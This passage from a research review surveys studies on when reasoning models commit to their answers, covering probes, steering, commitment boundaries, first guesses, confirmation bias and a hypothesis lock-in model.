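The probe worked worst on logical deduction, where the models gained the most from reasoning. But reasoning helped almost as much on the sports questions, where the AUC was above 0.9 for four of the five models. An answer can therefore be largely predictable in advance even when reasoning improves accuracy. The last column also shows that misleading reasoning often overturned predictable answers.

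A probe could predict the model's answer before the model has decided on it. For example, one question describes a soldier at Iwo Jima speaking into an iPhone. Activations that encode the mismatch would predict the answer, even if the model still needed its reasoning to use that information. However, the probe also seems to have predicted the model's mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B was right on 87.0% of the anachronism questions, so a probe that tracked only the correct answer would have an AUC of about 0.87 if the errors were evenly split. The actual AUC was 1.000.

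Steering experiments give more direct evidence. Cox and colleagues added a multiple of $w$ to the activations at every token after the prompt, which flipped more answers than adding a random direction of the same size. In one example, the model first answered a question about Lionel Messi correctly. When steered toward "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and then answered incorrectly.

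GPT-5-mini classified the reasoning behind such flipped answers. In a sample of 200, 47 responses reached the wrong answer logically from a false premise, as in the Messi example. Another 40 stated true premises and drew a conclusion that did not follow, and 108 had both faults. (GPT-5-mini judged the other five sound, presumably by mistake.)

GPT-4 gave its false factors of 9677 after writing "No", so conditioning on that answer could explain them. Conditioning on the answer cannot explain the false claim about Messi, which came before the answer was written. More generally, an answer fixed before any text is written must come from how the network processed the prompt. Written text can still strengthen the commitment afterwards, because the sentence about basketball then becomes part of the context.

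This experiment does not show that such commitments arise naturally, because the researchers pushed the model toward an answer. They kept pushing while it wrote the answer, which could explain why some conclusions did not follow from the premises. Stopping the push just before the final answer would show how much of the effect passes through the reasoning.

### Easy and hard questions for reasoning models

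The same method worked poorly on the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b. The AUC exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even there steering had a negligible effect on the model's answers. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models work out most of their answers in the chain of thought.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that whether reasoning prevents early commitment depends on the question. They trained probes on DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, and also forced the models to answer at different points in their reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash separately read the reasoning so far and reported whether the text indicated an answer. On MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge test, the probes and forced answers often matched the final answer from the start, well before Gemini could identify it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started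 near chance and improved gradually.

In 215 of 522 MMLU responses (41%), the probe's confidence in R1's final answer stayed at or above 90% from start to finish. In one of them, R1 went through all four options three times without the probe's confidence changing. Reconsiderations, backtracking and sudden realisations made up 2.0% of the steps in these responses and 4.5% in the others. Such language is therefore an imperfect sign of real uncertainty. The researchers found no consistent link between when a model expressed doubt and when the probe's prediction shifted.

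Smaller models distilled from R1 had less predictable answers early on, probably because the same questions were harder for them. Even R1's answers to easy questions were not completely fixed. Stopping as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the original accuracy.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) provides some causal evidence in reasoning models. Removing a direction linked to the answer token changed whether the answer was right in up to 55% of cases, with the highest rate in a 32-billion-parameter R1 model on logic problems. But removing that direction could also stop a model from expressing an answer it had reached by reasoning, so the result doesn't show when the answer formed.

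### The commitment boundary

If the answer forms during the reasoning, forced answers can show where. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions. They cut each chain of thought after every sentence, closed the reasoning and made the model answer. If $p_i$ is the model's confidence in its forced answer after sentence $i$, the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

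$$i^* = \arg\max_i \,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

In gpt-oss-20b's reasoning, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer usually emerged in one sentence. This boundary came after 43% to 68% of the tokens, depending on the dataset. For Gemma, it often came after only 13% to 23%. The text after the boundary often contained doubts and rechecks, but the model's confidence stayed high.

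To test whether the later text mattered, the researchers changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems by up to 5. Changing 20% of the numbers before the boundary left 61% of answers the same, compared with 95% when the changes came after it. Changing half the numbers left 27% and 72% the same, respectively.

The comparison exaggerates the difference because the model had less chance to recover when the earlier numbers were changed. In that condition, the researchers also deleted everything after the boundary, so the model had no later steps in which to catch the mistake. When they changed the later numbers, the intact earlier work was still in the context. Even so, corrupting half of the later numbers changed 28% of answers, so the model still used some of that text.

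The researchers kept only responses in which the model was wrong without reasoning and became much more confident in the right answer after reasoning. The boundary therefore mostly marks the point at which a model finds a correct answer, which it should keep. This selection left out many of the easiest questions, where answers form earliest. That may explain why Scalena and colleagues found that the model family mattered more than difficulty, whereas Boppana and colleagues found a large effect of difficulty.

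While reasoning before its final answer, gpt-oss-20b often held one or more confident guesses, with an average probability of 0.69, and then dropped them. On mathematics problems, responses with such guesses averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those that went straight to the final answer. Separate attempts at the same problem tended to pass through the same wrong guesses.

*The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) measured when Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images, settled on its wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. In 33.8% of these errors, the wrong option was already in the lead by the midpoint of the reasoning and stayed there. In the rest, the model settled on the wrong option later.

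### How often does further reasoning change an answer?

Forcing a model to answer partway through its reasoning can overstate its commitment, because it may give an answer that it would abandon if allowed to continue. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, at 90 points where it would already have answered a mathematics problem correctly. They inserted a sentence into its reasoning that claimed to have found an error and gave a wrong answer. When they forced an answer immediately, the model repeated the wrong one in 64.4% of cases. When they let it continue reasoning, it finished with the right answer in 93.6% of runs, compared with 94.4% without the inserted sentence.

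Simple autoregressive commitment predicts that the false claim should have done more damage, because it was in the model's own reasoning. But that reasoning also contained the model's earlier, correct work, and the model may have returned to it because it was right or because it came first. Inserting the correct answer after a wrong line of reasoning would help distinguish these explanations.

Without a misleading sentence, further reasoning rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one. The researchers took 379 points where the same model had the right answer and let it continue four times from each. On average, 3.6% of the continuations ended with a wrong answer, and from 348 of the points none did. Qwen3.5-2B, a 2026 model, had a right answer early on but ended with a wrong one in 1.9% of its responses.

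Long reasoning can look more harmful than it is. When Zhou and colleagues followed the same responses from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, the small model's accuracy rose by 8.5 points. Accuracy among the responses still unfinished at each length fell by 8.3 points because the model finished easy problems early, leaving the hard ones.

Reasoning models also seldom correct a wrong answer once they have reached one. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. They marked each possible answer in a response and compared it with the next. More than 90% of the reasoning between answers left the answer unchanged, and for most models less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The reasoning after the first answer used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

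The 90% figure includes right answers that a model rechecked and kept, so it doesn't measure how firmly models hold wrong ones. Suppose a model's first answer is right 70% of the time and its final answer 73% of the time. The extra reasoning has then fixed a net 3 of every 30 wrong answers, or 10%. The first answer in this study came after 52% to 83% of the tokens, on average, so it usually came from long reasoning rather than an initial guess.

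Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned two ordinary models on reasoning that stopped at either the first or the sixth appearance of an answer. Training on the longer version raised final accuracy by about 4 points. Almost all of the gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from later corrections.

A model can reach the right answer without correcting a mistake in its written reasoning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted errors into R1 models' reasoning on school mathematics problems. In 55% to 78% of cases, the model gave the right final answer although the error remained in its reasoning. It openly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases, so a count of visible corrections would miss most of these recoveries.

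### First impressions

Having a model guess before it reasons directly tests whether its first guesses survive. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) had three reasoning models answer each question 64 times without reasoning, then once with it. On competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1's most common guess was right 3.3% of the time and its reasoned answer 76.7% of the time, so on most problems it did not stick with its first guess.

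The guesses seemed to affect the length of the reasoning instead. Across three sets of questions, responses were 21% to 43% longer when the guess was further from the reasoned answer. Dang and colleagues suggest that a conflict between the two makes the model recheck its work. When they deleted the question from the prompt as soon as a 14-billion-parameter model had worked out an answer, the remaining reasoning was 31% to 53% shorter, with little change in accuracy. They argue that this stopped the question from triggering the initial guess again, but it also left the model with nothing to check its answer against.

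Reasoning before answering does not always correct a wrong first impression. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Of 210 responses, 194 recommended walking, 10 recommended driving and six gave no clear recommendation. With reasoning on, the model still recommended walking in 85% to 100% of sampled responses, depending on the system prompt. However, nine of the ten correct answers also came from this setting.

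Reasoning had seemed to help more in an earlier run, with error rates of 45% to 95%, but most of the apparent benefit disappeared when Jo raised the token limit from 1,024 to 4,096. The lower limit had cut off many responses before they reached an answer.

Jo then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" for 15 of 22 responses, compared with 4 of 23 readings from unrelated prompts. It also answered "walk" for five of the six responses that went on to recommend driving, which suggests that walking was the model's default and that the model occasionally overrode it late.

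These readings don't show that Qwen had committed to recommending walking before it began reasoning. At the start of the reply, the oracle read "walk" in only 6 of 16 responses that later recommended it, and chance could easily explain the difference from the unrelated prompts. Those prompts, about recipes or philosophy, are also a weak comparison because the oracle might read "walk" from any discussion of a short trip. The oracle's answers also depended on how its question was worded. When the activations included the written recommendation to walk, it identified that answer in 2 of 16 cases with an open question and in 11 of 16 when the question named both options.

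A simpler possible explanation is that Qwen interprets the question as one about short trips each time, and so reaches the same wrong answer by reasoning that leaves out where the car is. The repeated error would then come from a misunderstanding rather than from commitment to an answer it had already chosen.

### When longer reasoning supports a guess

When a model lacks the fact a question asks for, extra reasoning can produce apparent support for a guess but can't supply the fact. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 reasoning models without access to outside sources. Longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy for most of them. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b's rate of wrong answers rose by 25% from low to high reasoning effort.

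In one example, the model had to say when a researcher received an honour. At low effort, it considered a few possibilities and then declined to answer. At high effort, it first suggested "maybe in 2005". It then mentioned sources such as the person's CV, which it could not see, and became "fairly sure" of the year, but its answer was wrong. Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes.

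Most of the additional errors came from answering more often. On SimpleQA, 95.0% of gpt-oss-20b's new wrong answers were to questions it had declined to answer at low effort. The example shows how invented support might lead a model to answer, but not how often this happens.

The study also reports that wrong answers first appeared 45.7% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort. The high-effort reasoning was more than eight times as long, so the model probably wrote more before its first wrong answer at high effort, and far more after it. For example, if the low-effort reasoning took 100 tokens, the wrong answer would appear after about 46 tokens at low effort and about 138 at high effort.

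Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for the same bias in three ordinary models with seven or eight billion parameters. They used the probabilities of the answer options without reasoning as a measure of the model's initial belief, and calculated its strength from the entropy:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(A_i \mid Q) \ln P(A_i \mid Q)$$

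Here $P(A_i \mid Q)$ is the probability of option $i$ out of $n$, given the question. An entropy of 0 means the model puts all its probability on one option, and 1 means it spreads it evenly across all $n$.

The main analysis covered Mistral-7B on common-sense questions. When the model's entropy was low, it was more likely to keep its original answer, and its reasoning was shorter and focused less on rejecting the alternatives. Reasoning lowered its accuracy on these questions from 71.1% to 69.0%, but raised its accuracy on algebra questions from 21.7% to 34.3%.

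These correlations do not establish bias, because a model that strongly favours one option will tend to choose it again even if its reasoning is fair. Wan and colleagues also expected reasoning to help more when the prompt supplied the relevant facts, because the model would rely less on its own beliefs. On one set of questions, the gain from reasoning rose from 3.5 to 7.4 points for Mistral and from 2.6 to 5.7 for Llama 3, but fell from 3.5 to 2.6 for OLMo 2.

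Long reasoning can also repeat an error in different words. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, found that some reasoning models produce what look like new approaches but keep the same flawed idea. Models trained first on examples of long reasoning and then with reinforcement learning did this less often than models with only one of these stages. DeepSeek-R1, which had both, scored 28.5% on SimpleQA, compared with 23.8% for the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3. Qwen2.5-32B's score fell from 9.7% to 5.9% when it was trained with only reinforcement learning.

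### Testing the hypothesis lock-in model

In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) describe how a first guess could become permanent. In their hypothesis lock-in model, they assume that a language model picks a hypothesis at the start and that all later reasoning is conditioned on it and tends to support it. They also assume that the language model's stated confidence rises as this support accumulates, and that its final answer is right only if the first hypothesis was.

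If the first hypothesis is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, accuracy stays at $1 - \varepsilon$ however long the model reasons. With an average confidence of $c(B)$ after an amount of reasoning $B$, the overconfidence is

$$c(B) - (1 - \varepsilon)$$

Since $c(B)$ rises and $\varepsilon$ is fixed, more reasoning should make the model more overconfident without making it more accurate.

The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B on 47 trick questions with four levels of reasoning, and the main predictions failed. Accuracy rose from 46.1% with no reasoning to 73.9% with the most. If both figures cover the same questions, reasoning must have fixed at least half of the wrong answers. Overconfidence fell from 0.49 to 0.25. These figures imply that average confidence rose only from about 0.95 to 0.98, so it was already near its maximum without any reasoning.

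Some details fit the model better. Llama gave the same wrong answer to a logic question with no reasoning and with brief reasoning, stating complete confidence both times. Accuracy fell from 73.2% with brief reasoning to 65.3% with a step-by-step solution, then rose again at the highest level of reasoning. But only 42% of the study's responses were usable, so the accuracy figures for each level may be based on different questions.

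The study's calibration errors also can't be correct as published. By the formula in the paper, the calibration error can't be smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy. That gap was at least 0.245 at every level, but the published errors range from 0.015 to 0.104.

Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that real models can revise their first hypothesis. The recovery from misleading sentences in Zhou and colleagues' experiment suggests that revision can be the normal outcome, at least in mathematics and after the model has done some correct work. A harder test would put a wrong guess at the start of the reasoning and vary how long the model reasons afterwards. If the model is locked in to that guess, the extra reasoning should not improve its accuracy.
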